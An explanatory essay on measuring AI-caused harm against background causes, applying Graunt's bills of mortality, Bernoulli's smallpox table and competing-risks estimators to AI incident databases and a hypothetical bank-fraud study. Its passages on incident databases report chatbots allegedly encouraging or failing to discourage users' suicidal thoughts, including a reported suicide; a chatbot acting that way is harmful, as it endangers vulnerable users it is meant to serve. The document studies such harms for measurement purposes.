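# Separating AI-caused harm from background causes: competing-risks methods and AI incident databases

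## Graunt's tables of deaths and today's AI incident databases

Governments use cause-of-death statistics to see how many people die of cancer or drowning, for example, and whether those numbers are rising. The practice goes back to John Graunt, a London cloth dealer who in 1662 published a study of the city's printed burial lists. Statisticians now analyze such data with the theory of competing risks. It applies when any of several causes can bring about an end and the first to act closes the observation (someone who has died of heart failure can no longer die of cancer), and it gives a separate rate for each cause. More recently, researchers have begun to collect AI incidents, events of alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system reportedly played a part, and to publish them in databases that draw mostly on news reports. If the methods used for deaths also worked for these records,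 they would show how much of the harm comes from AI systems and how much would have happened anyway.

When a man who has talked to a chatbot every night for months dies by suicide, the chatbot may have encouraged him, or it may have made no difference. People who never use chatbots also die by suicide, as do people who use them only to find recipes. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that general-purpose AI systems have reached billions of users. In a population that large, many suicides will follow chatbot use without being caused by it. A reporter can establish that the man died and that he had used the chatbot, but nobody can observe what he would have done without it. A count of such reports therefore includes an unknown number of users who would have died anyway.

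### The bills and the searchers

Graunt worked from the bills of mortality, weekly sheets issued by London's parish clerks. He describes them in *Natural and Political Observations upon the Bills of Mortality*, whose fifth edition (1676) appears in *The Economic Writings of Sir William Petty*. Some have credited Petty, a friend of Graunt's, with writing the book. Graunt believed that the plague of 1592 had prompted the first bills. An unbroken weekly series began at the end of 1603, and from 1629 the printed bills also listed the diseases and accidents that people had died of.

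Old women called searchers, sworn in by the parish, named those causes. When someone died, the tolling bell or the sexton alerted them, and they went to the house, looked at the body, asked questions and settled on a cause. The parish clerk took the results to the clerks' hall on Tuesday night. The hall printed the bill on Wednesday, and households that paid four shillings a year received it on Thursday. The searchers had no medical training, and physicians took little interest in their findings, according to Newton's *Parochial Registration and the Bills of Mortality* (2012). The bill for 1632 lists 1,797 deaths from consumption, 1,108 from fever, 628 under "aged", 470 under "teeth", 62 under "suddenly", 13 under "planet" (a sudden death blamed on the planets) and one person "affrighted".

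Graunt added up twenty years of these sheets and got 229,250 deaths. The bills did not match ages to causes, so he estimated child deaths by adding up those from causes that he thought affected children under four or five, among them thrush, convulsions, rickets, teeth and worms. These came to 71,124, about a third of the total. He added half of the 12,210 deaths from smallpox, measles and a few similar causes, and concluded that about 36 per cent of children died before the age of six. (This percentage is correct only if the 16,000 or so plague deaths are first subtracted from the total, which gives 77,229 out of 213,250.) He also listed causes of death that people dreaded, so that they could judge "the hazard they are in". Murder accounted for 86 of the 229,250 deaths and leprosy for six.

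Graunt checked the labels by asking what an ordinary person could see. A searcher could recognise a drowning or a case of smallpox, and she could truthfully report that a corpse was emaciated even if she could not tell which wasting disease was responsible. Graunt thought that was enough for many purposes. If a man of seventy-five died of a cough and might otherwise have lived to ninety, he saw little harm in counting him among the aged. He was stricter about lunacy. The bills listed 158 deaths under that heading, few of them from outside the asylum at Bedlam, and he distinguished lunatics who died of any cause, such as fever, from people who died because of their madness. The same distinction applies between chatbot users who die and people who die because of a chatbot.

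### Syphilis, rickets and the plague of 1625

In three places Graunt went beyond general caution and tested a heading against other evidence.

The first was syphilis, which the English called the French pox. The bills attributed only 392 of the 229,250 deaths to it. Graunt found this hard to reconcile with the common claim that a great part of men had caught the disease at some time, so he made enquiries. He found that all 392 deaths had been reported by the clerks of two parishes, St Giles's and St Martin's in the Fields, where the worst brothels stood. Deaths from the hospitals that treated the disease were recorded as ulcers and sores. Elsewhere the searchers recorded the deaths as consumption, since both diseases left a wasted body, and Graunt thought that a cup of ale and a double fee had also discouraged them from looking closely. Only "hated persons" and people whose noses the disease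 had eaten away were recorded as dying of it. Graunt offered no corrected total, but the reporting pattern was enough to discredit the old one, because a common disease would not cause deaths in only two parishes.

Rickets posed a different problem. The heading first appeared in 1634, with 14 deaths, and by 1660 it had 521. Either a new disease had arrived or the searchers had found a new name for an old one. Graunt looked for the older heading most likely to have held such deaths before 1634 and settled on "livergrown", because some bills lumped it together with rickets. A mere change of name moves deaths from one heading to another and leaves the sum alone, so he added the two up:

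| Year | Livergrown | Rickets | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1629 | 94 | none | 94 |
| 1633 | 82 | none | 82 |
| 1634 | 77 | 14 | 91 |
| 1636 | 99 | 50 | 149 |
| 1660 | 15 | 521 | 536 |

The sum had grown about sixfold since 1634, much faster than total burials, and Graunt concluded that rickets was a new disease. He applied the same test to convulsions and concluded that the increase came from confusion in the accounts. Deaths recorded as convulsions rose from 52 in 1629 to 709 in 1636, but those recorded as "chrisoms and infants" (a chrisom was a baby who died soon after baptism) fell from 2,596 to 1,895 over the same years, so the combined total barely changed, from 2,648 to 2,604.

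Newton's evidence makes the conclusion about rickets less secure. By 1800 the deaths recorded as rickets in the bills had fallen from several hundred a year to less than one, even though London's smoke was thickening and smoke blocks the sunlight children need to make vitamin D. Archaeologists have found the disease in 15 to 20 per cent of the skeletons analysed from London burials of the sixteenth to nineteenth centuries. Newton infers that the word went out of use. She adds that a few large suburban parishes could sway the figures for the whole city by changing their vocabulary, perhaps when a new searcher replaced one who had died. If the label could fade while the disease persisted, it could also have spread faster than the disease in Graunt's day. His sum covered only the headings he thought to include, so deaths that had moved into rickets from consumption or the large infant headings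 would have looked like new ones.

Graunt estimated how many plague deaths in 1625 had been recorded under other causes. The clerks had put 35,417 deaths under plague and 18,848 under everything else. Graunt distrusted this split because 1625 had been as deadly as 1603, judging by the ratio of christenings to burials, yet plague made up four-fifths of the burials in 1603 and only seven-tenths in 1625. He wrote that between 7,000 and 8,000 people died in ordinary years before and after, so about 11,000 of the 18,848 deaths were more than a normal year would produce. He moved these to plague, raising the plague total to about 46,000 out of 54,000, close enough to the 1603 proportion to satisfy him.

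Graunt's summary, that "about ¼ part more" died of plague than the clerks had returned, is imprecise, because the 11,000 extra plague deaths are a quarter of the corrected plague total but 31 per cent of the recorded one. He also applied the quarter to 1636, which moved 2,600 deaths to plague and left 10,359 under other causes, a number he treated as normal for the period.

Graunt's correction used two kinds of evidence. The first was the label, which he kept wherever the searchers had recorded plague. The second was an excess, the number of events above the background rate, which is how often the same harm occurs without the suspected cause. He could have reached roughly 46,000 without the labels by subtracting an ordinary year's burials from the year's total. But an excess alone doesn't identify its cause, since a famine or a bad outbreak of fever would also produce one. Graunt could attribute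 this excess to plague because the searchers, however careless, had already recorded two-thirds of the year's deaths as plague.

The answer also depends heavily on which year counts as ordinary. Graunt gives 11,000 deaths for 1623 and about 12,000 for 1624, when plague killed only eleven people. Against a baseline of 12,000, the excess under other headings falls from 11,000 to less than 7,000. Graunt also did not adjust for people leaving the city, so his method understates the excess. He estimated that two-fifths of Londoners fled in the great plague years, so fewer remained to die of ordinary causes, and the expected number of deaths should have been lower than in a normal year.

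### Three databases of AI incidents

Today, the AI Incident Database (AIID) does the work closest to that of the searchers. Members of the public and subject experts submit documents, mostly news stories, and editors write up the events they accept. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an event of alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. Under the guide, editors apply a but-for test, asking whether the harm would have happened in much the same way without the system. Near harm requires intervention from outside the system. If a scammer uses a cloned voice to persuade someone to transfer money and a bank employee stops the transfer, the event qualifies. If a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually does not. Because the editors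 do not adjudicate every claim, titles often include "allegedly" or "reportedly".

The AIID records each event or traceable episode as an incident, with its own ID and a short account. News stories, court filings and official notices are attached to the incident as reports, so a lawsuit over an old event normally adds a report without adding an incident. Editors reject forecasts, laboratory failures without consequences, and aggregate claims that they cannot break down into identifiable events. On 21 September 2026 the highest ID on the home page was 1697, which may not equal the number of incidents because editors retire duplicate IDs.

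Between May and July 2026 the editors added 148 incident IDs. In Atherton (2026), *AI Incident Roundup*, the largest groups are scams and impersonation, with 27, and political influence operations, with 25. Eleven concern chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal dangers. One of those, Incident 1535, is a real case like that of the man in the example above. A web developer in Montreal died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT in which its maker, OpenAI, allegedly failed to intervene. Atherton warns against reading the groups as frequencies. About fifteen of the 148 entries come from Kosovo, because reports of faked election videos there led him to search the local press and work backwards. Treating the batch as a sample of the world would make Kosovo, with its small population, look like a centre of AI harm, much as reporting practices made Graunt's two parishes look like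 a centre of syphilis.

Incident IDs can also represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts in a US user, or failed to discourage them. They found two incidents for 2024, both individual suicides, and twelve for 2025. The twelve were six individual cases, three safety tests in which researchers had elicited such responses, and three composite entries, one of which rested on a statement by OpenAI about its users. They estimated that the entries represented two harmful conversations for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The number of entries rose sixfold, but the estimated number of conversations rose at least five-thousandfold, mostly because a few entries cover thousands of users each.

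The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compiles its incident database with software, whereas the AIID uses editors. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, first from summaries and then article by article, with the most common label deciding. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones on file and merges those it classifies as matching. Articles can be added to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that a story appearing later is likely to enter as a separate event. News of a lawsuit filed a year after a death would therefore tend to raise the OECD's count but not the AIID's.

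The OECD's definition is also broader. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. On 2 December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed a single total of about 19,533 incidents and hazards. Many of the hazards are only warnings. Entries dated the day before include a statement by Denmark's central bank about AI-driven cyber risks, a credit agency's stress test after which no rating had changed, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit. Comparing this total with the AIID's 1697 therefore cannot show which database has missed more.

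The monitor does have a denominator of a kind, the volume of AI news. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of that news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) likewise tracks 14 themes, such as synthetic media and child safety, by their share of coverage. These shares depend on what journalists cover, and would fall if they wrote more about AI companies' stock prices, even if the number of people harmed did not change.

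A third resource, the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), applies a language model to reports from the AIID and collects no events of its own, so a trend that appears in both is only one piece of evidence. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives the number of incidents as 1,600. The initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories of harm with five levels each, from negligible to catastrophic. One incident can count in several categories, and "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. Because the model rates each incident separately, it misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

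It is still uncertain how well the model rates incident reports. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared its ratings with an expert consensus on ten reports. According to the taxonomy page, the model agreed with the consensus about as closely as two human experts agree with each other. The tracker's main page still describes a systematic validation as unfinished, and ten reports are too few to show how often the model errs on rarer kinds of harm.

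### Deaths from all causes, incidents from one

The London bills covered deaths from every cause, whereas an AI incident database contains only events that somebody has already connected with AI. This difference matters more than the skill of the people or models that assign the labels, because nearly everything Graunt did relied on having counts for the other causes. He could see that murder was rare by comparing it with 229,250 other deaths. He checked the count for rickets against the count for livergrown, and he could find the missing plague deaths because the bills still included them under other causes.

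Unlike Graunt's bills, an AI incident database does not list harms from other causes. It omits suicides in which nobody mentioned a chatbot and frauds in which the caller used his own voice. If entries for voice-cloning scams double in a year, criminals may have found new victims, or they may have switched to cloned voices for frauds they would have committed anyway. In the second case, ordinary telephone fraud should have fallen by about as much. Graunt's sum would distinguish the two, but it requires figures for ordinary fraud, which the database lacks. Without data on other causes, it is also impossible to find AI harms that were recorded under them. Atherton has told TIME that reported cases are only a fraction of what people experience.

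The AIID also lacks a count of the population at risk. Atherton and McGregor state that it provides no comprehensive denominator for risk rates, and they caution researchers against treating incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible denominator. Graunt had no census either, and most of his figures are shares of deaths rather than rates among the living. But he could estimate the population from christenings, burials and counts of families, and he arrived at about 460,000 Londoners.

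The right denominator is exposure: contact with the suspected cause, such as using a chatbot or travelling in an automated car, measured in people, time or miles. Events divided by exposure give a rate. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw incident count mixes up at least three quantities, which one can write as a product:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that reach the record

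If the left side doubles, any factor on the right may be the cause. Twice as many people may be using the systems with the same risk to each person, the systems may have become more dangerous, or reporters may have become more alert.

Even a perfect measure of exposure leaves the background in place, because harm per unit of exposure still includes the harm that users would have suffered anyway. Removing it takes a comparison with people who were not exposed and who otherwise resemble those who were:

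rate ratio = rate among the exposed ÷ rate among comparable unexposed people

excess = observed events −

In an invented example, one million people use a chatbot for a year, and comparable people who do not use it die by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year. One would expect 100 suicides among the users. If 110 occur, the rate ratio is 1.1 and the excess is 10. These figures do not show which 10 deaths were the excess, just as Graunt could not have identified which graves held his 11,000. The calculation also depends on the two groups being comparable. People in distress may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, which would push the ratio above 1 even if the chatbot had no effect.

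Suppose that journalists wrote about six of the 110 deaths. An incident database would hold six entries, and it would hold the same six if only 90 users had died and the chatbot had prevented more deaths than it caused, because a list of harms does not record deaths that did not happen. The six entries therefore cannot show whether the excess is positive, though they may still be well worth reading to learn how a conversation goes wrong.

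Of the published research on AI incidents, the work of Mengesha and colleagues comes closest to Graunt's approach. They estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and classify a problem by the direction of each. A problem is "escalating" if exposure and harm per unit of exposure are both rising, and "mitigating" if exposure grows while harm per unit falls. They do not classify a problem if the evidence is too weak to support even an order-of-magnitude estimate. Unlike a raw count, this method can distinguish a system that has become more dangerous from one that is only used more, but it cannot separate harm caused by AI from harm with other causes. Their study of self-harm counts conversations in which a chatbot responds badly, so every event involves AI by definition and the calculation includes no background rate. It remains unknown how many deaths follow from such conversations,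 and how many of those people would have died anyway.

A search of the preprint server arXiv found no paper that applies competing-risks methods to AI incident data. It did find general tools such as *comprisk* (2026), a Python package whose standard example is a patient who may die of heart failure or of another cause. Work may exist outside arXiv, but the way incident data are collected gives a reason for the gap. A competing-risks study follows each person in a group until one of the competing events occurs or the study ends. An incident database records only harms that have already occurred and have a suspected cause, so it leaves out people who were not harmed.

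## Computing a rate for each cause

*Mathematical epidemiology*, a review of that field, credits Graunt with the first approach to a theory of competing risks, though he worked mostly with shares of burials. A disease's share of burials can rise because other diseases have become rarer. To learn whether people are more likely to die of the disease than before, one has to divide deaths from the disease by the number of people who could still have died of it at the time. Daniel Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician with a medical degree, attempted this for smallpox a century after Graunt.

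### Bernoulli's smallpox table

Eighteenth-century doctors could protect a child from smallpox by inoculation, deliberately giving the child what they hoped would be a mild case. A few children died from the inoculation. Bernoulli wanted to know what a country would gain by inoculating everyone, so he had to "disentangle smallpox mortality from the total mortality" at each age. The Paris Academy of Sciences heard his memoir in 1760 and printed it in 1766. Sally Blower republished an English translation in 2004 as *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox*.

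Bernoulli had no record of smallpox deaths by age. The astronomer Edmund Halley had drawn up a table for Breslau of how many people survived to each age, but it gave no causes. Burial lists gave causes (smallpox accounted for 19,745 of 260,875 deaths in one set of London figures) but usually no ages, as *How history of mathematics can help to face a crisis situation* explains. Bernoulli bridged the gap with two assumptions. Each year, smallpox attacks one in eight of the people who have never had it, and it kills one in eight of those it attacks, whatever their age. From these he derived the share of people alive at age x who have never had the disease, where e is the base of natural logarithms:

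share never infected at age x = 8 ÷ (7e^(x/8) + 1)

Bernoulli's table begins with 1,300 newborns, of whom 1,000 reached their first birthday. According to the formula, 896 of those 1,000 had never had smallpox. The average of 1,300 and 896 is 1,098, so about that many children were at risk of infection during the year. An eighth of them, 137, caught smallpox, and an eighth of those, 17.1, died. Bernoulli attributed the remaining 283 deaths to all other diseases, then repeated the calculation for each year of age.

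Bernoulli calculated 98.3 smallpox deaths by age 24, or one for every 13 births, which agrees with the burial lists. The agreement is weak support, because he had chosen both of his one-eighth figures to suit what he already knew about smallpox, and the correct total hid errors at particular ages. *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited* (Dietz and Heesterbeek, 2002) combined the ages of 1,455 people who died of smallpox in The Hague with fatality figures from Verona, and found that the risk of catching the disease peaked at around age seven and the risk of dying from it was lowest at around fifteen.

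Daw (1979), in *Smallpox and the double decrement table*, credits Bernoulli with the first life table that divides deaths between two causes. Bernoulli also recalculated the table without smallpox. In that version, 644 of 1,300 children reached age 25, compared with 565 in Halley's figures, and life expectancy at birth rose from 26 years 7 months to 29 years 9 months. The recalculation requires the further assumption that people spared by smallpox would die of other diseases at the same rate as everyone else.

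The French mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert published a simpler method in 1761. He divided the number of people who die of a disease at each age by the number alive at that age, which gives the disease's death rate at that age. The method needs no theory of infection, so it isn't limited to infectious diseases like smallpox. Dietz and Heesterbeek note that Karn later applied it to cancer, tuberculosis and heart disease. Bernoulli may never have learned of it. D'Alembert had attacked his memoir before it was printed, and Bernoulli told Leonhard Euler in 1768 that he had long since stopped reading d'Alembert's work.

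D'Alembert's ratio is close to what statisticians now call a cause-specific rate, which is the number of events from one cause per unit of time among those still at risk. An analyst can calculate it without Bernoulli's assumptions, but only if someone has recorded a cause for each death. Anyone who tries to estimate AI's part in fraud from total losses alone has to assume much or all of the answer, as Bernoulli did.

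### Setting up the count

In a hypothetical example, a bank follows 100,000 customers for a year to find out how many lose money to AI-enabled fraud, such as a phone call in a cloned voice. Before counting anything, the bank must decide who belongs to the population, when observation starts, what ends it, and which causes to distinguish.

The population is all customers who could lose money to fraud, including the great majority who will lose nothing. Observation starts on 1 January. Anyone who joins later should count as at risk only from the day of joining, because the bank would not have recorded an earlier loss. Medical studies face the same problem. Andersen, Abildstrom and Rosthøj (2002), in *Competing risks as a multi-state model*, followed 5,983 heart-attack patients who had left hospital alive, measuring time from the attack. Patients who died on the ward could not appear in the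 data, so the researchers corrected for the late entry of the others. A study of chatbot users that enrolled only people who had used the product for six months would need a similar correction.

The bank stops observing each customer after their first fraud loss. In a study of mortality, death necessarily ends observation, but here the cutoff is the bank's choice. A customer who pays a forged invoice in March may well fall for a cloned voice in July, and the July loss will not count. The results therefore describe which kind of fraud causes customers' first losses, not the total damage. To measure that, the bank would need methods that allow repeated events.

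Every loss must fall under exactly one cause. The bank uses two causes, "AI-enabled" and "other". *Principled Estimation and Prediction with Competing Risks* (Del Sole, Lijoi and Prünster, 2026) describes such a design as a set of states. Everyone starts in the same state (alive, or in this case not yet defrauded), each cause leads to its own end state, and a customer can move at most once.

### From rates to cumulative incidence

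Let t₁, t₂ and so on be the times at which losses occur, in order. Just before time tᵢ, r(tᵢ) customers are still at risk, which means that they are under observation and have not had a loss. At tᵢ, dₖ(tᵢ) of them have a loss from cause k, and d(tᵢ) is the number of losses from all causes together. Then:

rate from cause k at tᵢ = dₖ(tᵢ) ÷ r(tᵢ)

The reasoning behind this ratio is short. Aalen, Andersen and colleagues (2010), in *History of applications of martingales in survival analysis*, start from the idea that the number of events to expect at any moment is the rate multiplied by the number of people at risk. If one knows the events and the people at risk, division gives the rate. In continuous time the cause-specific hazard hₖ(t) is the limit of the same ratio as the interval shrinks. T stands for the time of a person's first event, and the vertical bar means "given that":

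hₖ(t) = limit, as Δ approaches 0, of P(t ≤ T < t + Δ, and the cause is k | T ≥ t) ÷ Δ

The old life tables used intervals of a year or more. In 1958 Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier showed that the method works just as well when the intervals are so short that each contains at most one event. Such short intervals had become useful in clinical trials, where doctors followed small numbers of patients from day to day. The fraud example uses two half-year intervals so that a reader can check it by hand.

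In the first half-year, the bank labels 50 losses AI-enabled and 450 other. All 100,000 customers are at risk, so the AI-enabled rate is 50 ÷ 100,000, or 0.05 per cent per half-year. The 500 customers who lost money then drop out of the at-risk group, leaving 99,500. In the second half-year, the bank labels 150 losses AI-enabled and 350 other, so the AI-enabled rate is 150 ÷ 99,500, or about 0.151 per cent, roughly triple the earlier rate.

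A manager planning a compensation fund will want to know what share of customers AI-enabled fraud reaches over the whole year. This is the cumulative incidence, and one cannot get it just by adding the two rates, because they have different denominators. To have a first loss in the second half-year, a customer must get through the first half-year without one. Let S(tᵢ) be the share of customers who are still free of any loss after tᵢ, starting from S(t₀) = 1. Then:

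S(tᵢ) = S(tᵢ₋₁) × (1 − d(tᵢ) ÷ r(tᵢ))

Fₖ(t) = sum, over all tᵢ up to t, of S(tᵢ₋₁) × dₖ(tᵢ) ÷ r(tᵢ)

Fₖ(t) is the cumulative incidence of cause k by time t. Each term multiplies the chance of getting that far without a loss by the rate from cause k at that point. Statisticians call this the Aalen–Johansen estimator, after Aalen and Johansen (1978), in *An Empirical Transition Matrix for Non-homogeneous Markov Chains Based on Censored Observations*, who extended Kaplan and Meier's method to people moving between any finite number of states. For the bank it works out as follows:

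| | First half-year | Second half-year | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers at risk at the start, r | 100,000 | 99,500 | |
| AI-enabled losses | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Other losses | 450 | 350 | 800 |
| AI-enabled rate | 0.050% | 0.151% | |
| Other rate | 0.450% | 0.352% | |
| Share free of loss at the start, S | 1 | 0.995 | |
| Cumulative incidence, AI-enabled | 0.05% | + 0.15% | 0.2% |
| Cumulative incidence, other | 0.45% | + 0.35% | 0.8% |

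The two cumulative incidences add up to 1 per cent, and the remaining 99 per cent of customers had no loss.

Dividing 200 losses by 100,000 customers also gives 0.2 per cent, but only because no customers left the bank. Suppose 9,500 customers had closed their accounts at mid-year without having lost anything, and the same 150 and 350 losses had then occurred among the 90,000 who remained. Simple division would still give 0.2 per cent, because it treats the customers who left as if the bank had observed them all year. The estimator would give 0.05 per cent plus 0.995 × 150 ÷ 90,000, or about 0.216 per cent.

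Statisticians call the customers who left "censored" because the bank stopped observing them before anything happened, though they may still lose money to fraud elsewhere. Using the estimator means assuming that they would have fared like the customers who stayed. That is reasonable if they moved abroad for work, but less so if they closed their accounts because scammers had started calling them.

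### What the rates add

The cumulative incidence of one cause depends on the rates of all of them. If far more customers lost money to ordinary fraud in January, fewer would be left to have a first loss from a cloned voice in July. The cumulative incidence of AI-enabled fraud would then fall even if scammers using AI were as successful as ever with the remaining customers. This effect matters little for the bank, where 1 per cent of customers are affected, but it can be large for elderly patients or in long studies. The rates are therefore better for judging whether a danger is growing, while a bank can use cumulative incidence to estimate how many customers to prepare for.

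Separate rates can also reveal differences that a single total would hide. Of the 5,983 heart patients, 1,659 died during follow-up: 536 suddenly from cardiovascular causes, 725 from cardiovascular causes but not suddenly, and 398 from other causes. Andersen and colleagues found that men's rate of sudden cardiovascular death was 34 per cent higher than that of women of the same age. For cardiovascular deaths that were not sudden, the gap was only 5 per cent, which could be due to chance. Analysing all deaths together gave a gap of 18 per cent, too low for the sudden cardiovascular deaths and too high for the other cardiovascular deaths. A bank could compare older and younger customers in the same way, and might find that age affects the rate of fraud involving cloned voices but not the rate involving stolen card numbers.

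The probability that a loss at a given time carries a particular label is the rate for that label divided by the sum of all the rates. In the example, the probability for the AI label rises from 10 per cent in the first half-year to 30 per cent in the second. Del Sole and colleagues use this ratio to build what they call a prediction curve. With data on skin-cancer patients, they use it to estimate how likely a death at a given time is to be from melanoma. The ratio comes closer than anything else in the calculation to describing an individual event, but it gives the probability that investigators will file a loss under AI, which is not the same as the probability that the customer would have kept the money in a world without AI.

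Prentice, Kalbfleisch, Peterson and colleagues (1978) showed that cause-specific hazards are "the basic estimable quantities" in such data. These hazards describe the rate of each cause while all the causes are operating. The bank's figures therefore give the rate of AI-enabled fraud among customers who also face ordinary fraud, but they do not show what either rate would be if the other kind of fraud disappeared. Many statisticians had instead assumed that each person has a hidden failure time for every cause, of which only the earliest is observed. Each bank customer would then have one date for an ordinary fraud and another for an AI-enabled one. Prentice and colleagues objected that this model rests on unwarranted assumptions and lacks a physical meaning, and that the data cannot determine the hidden times.

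### Treating other losses as censoring

Analysts often take a shortcut at this point. They treat customers who lose money to ordinary fraud as if they had merely closed their accounts, and apply the Kaplan–Meier formula to the AI-enabled losses alone:

1 − (1 − 50 ÷ 100,000) × (1 − 150 ÷ 99,500) = 0.2007%

The correct answer was 0.2 per cent, so the shortcut has added less than one customer in 100,000.

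Andersen and colleagues point out that an analyst who wants only the cause-specific rates may treat events from other causes as censored, because people who have those events do leave the group at risk. Using the Kaplan–Meier formula to turn the rates into a probability is a mistake, because it treats a customer who has had an ordinary loss like one who has closed an account. The customer who closed an account can still have a first loss elsewhere, but the one who has had an ordinary loss cannot. The formula therefore estimates how many customers would have an AI-enabled loss if ordinary fraud did not happen first, and even that estimate is valid only if the two kinds of fraud occur independently.

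The shortcut never gives too low a figure, and Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025) show in *Competing Risks* how far it can be too high. Of the people who would have had the event by a given date if no other cause had intervened, some are reached first by another cause, and their share is the proportional error. At the bank that share is under 1 per cent, because ordinary fraud reaches only 0.8 per cent of customers in a year. If all the losses in the example were fifty times as common, a quarter of the customers would drop out of the count in the first half-year. The correct cumulative incidence of AI-enabled fraud would then be 10 per cent, and the shortcut would give 12.25 per cent.

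The shortcut's error depends on when the competing events happen as well as how often. Espuny-Pujol (2026), in *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks*, considers 100 hypothetical patients followed for six years, of whom 30 relapse, 40 die without relapsing, and 30 do neither. The risk of relapse is 30 per cent whatever the order of events. If all the deaths come first, only 60 patients are left when the relapses begin, and the shortcut gives 30 out of 60, or 50 per cent. If the relapses come first, all 100 patients are still being followed when they begin, and the shortcut gives the correct 30 per cent.

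Espuny-Pujol then measured the error in six real medical datasets and found errors of 0.4 to 14.6 percentage points. The largest was in a dataset of 241 people with a blood condition that can develop into cancer. Over 25 years, 58 of them developed the cancer and 145 died without it, so the cumulative incidence was 24.1 per cent, but the shortcut gave 38.6 per cent.

Two of the other datasets help explain why the bank's error is so small. Competing events made up about 40 per cent of all events in both a leukaemia study and a liver-disease study, yet the error was 7.7 points in the first and 0.4 in the second. Espuny-Pujol takes this as evidence that the frequency of competing events is not enough to predict the error. The order of events was also nearly the same in the two studies, but 58 per cent of the leukaemia patients had an event of some kind, compared with 11 per cent of the liver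 patients. A competing cause can account for most of the events and still add little error to the estimate if nearly everyone experiences neither event, as with the bank's customers.

Doctors who study the old or the very ill cannot rely on that. Jeanselme and colleagues cite a review of 50 medical papers that found competing risks in 70 per cent of them, with more than half failing to handle them properly. They add that the error is larger for groups that face more competing events, so the shortcut can distort comparisons between groups as well as totals. For fraud losses or suicides over a year or two, the choice of formula will rarely change the answer much. It would matter in a study that followed elderly chatbot users for twenty years, since many would die of other causes.

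### Who holds the data

The calculation for the bank used six counts and a fixed starting date. An AI incident database could supply only two of those counts, the 50 and the 150, and at best only part of each.

| Input | In an AI incident database? | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | No | Banks (customers), platforms (users), census offices (residents) |
| Start of observation or exposure | Only for some individual cases | Banks (account openings), platforms (usage logs) |
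| Date of the first event | Often approximate, and sometimes only the date of the news | Banks (loss reports), death registers (dates of death) |
| Events linked to AI | Some, if they were reported and the editors accepted them | Banks, if their investigators record the method; coroners, if they look into chatbot use |
| Events from other causes | No | Banks and police (other fraud), death registers (other deaths) |
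| People who leave observation | No | Banks (closed accounts), platforms (inactive users), death and migration registers |

A bank is unusually well placed to compute a rate for each cause because it has the customers, dates and losses in one system. Its data on how each fraud was carried out is less reliable. Customers can say that the caller sounded like their daughter, but they may not know whether software produced the voice, and some losses will have no method recorded.

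Different organisations hold the data needed to compute a suicide rate among chatbot users. A death register records deaths and their causes, but normally not who used a chatbot. The chatbot company has the usage logs, but often will not learn that a user has died. To compute the rate, someone would have to link the two sets of records person by person, which requires access to private conversations and medical data, or at least confirmation that they exist.

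Incident reports can still help with the definitions. A bank deciding what to file under "AI-enabled" could read the database's accounts of cloned voices and faked video calls, then write rules that its investigators can apply to each loss. Ten well-documented cases would be more useful for this than a count of all entries.

### What the labels leave open

Random variation is a lesser concern in the bank's results. With 200 AI-enabled losses among 100,000 customers, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the cumulative incidence runs from about 0.17 to 0.23 per cent. The AI-enabled rate in the second half-year was between about 2.2 and 4.1 times the rate in the first, a rise too large to be chance.

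These intervals are calculated as if every label were correct. The bank recorded 500 losses in each half-year, and AI-enabled losses rose by exactly as much as the others fell, much like convulsions and infant deaths in Graunt's bills. Criminals may have switched to cloned voices. Or the bank may have trained its investigators in June to recognise cloned voices, and they began to label as AI-enabled the kind of loss they had previously called ordinary telephone fraud. Or AI may have brought 100 new victims while ordinary fraud declined. All three explanations produce the same six counts, so the formulas give 0.2 per cent in each case.

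## Deciding whether AI caused a recorded event

The bank's rates depend on someone having classified 200 of its 1,000 fraud losses as AI-enabled. Before writing rules for such classifications, an analyst has to choose whether to treat AI as a category of cause, as Graunt treated plague, or as an exposure, as epidemiologists treat smoking in studies of lung cancer.

### Cause or exposure

Plague often left marks on the body that a searcher could recognise, but smoking is harder to identify as a cause of death. When a smoker dies of lung cancer, the doctor records the disease as the cause, because people who have never smoked also die of it and no examination can prove that this patient would not have developed it without smoking. The standard US death certificate has a separate question about whether tobacco use contributed, but official statistics still count the death under the disease.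 Researchers established how dangerous smoking is by comparing death rates among smokers and non-smokers.

An AI system can be part of a harmful event or something the person was exposed to beforehand. If an automated car steers into a lane that its software wrongly classified as empty, the system's action is part of the crash, and the vehicle's logs should show it. A cloned voice used in a fraud is likewise part of the fraud. But when someone dies by suicide after months of chatbot conversations, suicide is the cause of death, competing with causes such as heart disease and road accidents, and the chatbot is an exposure. A separate category for "suicides caused by chatbots" would require investigators to decide whether the chatbot caused each death, which nobody can observe.

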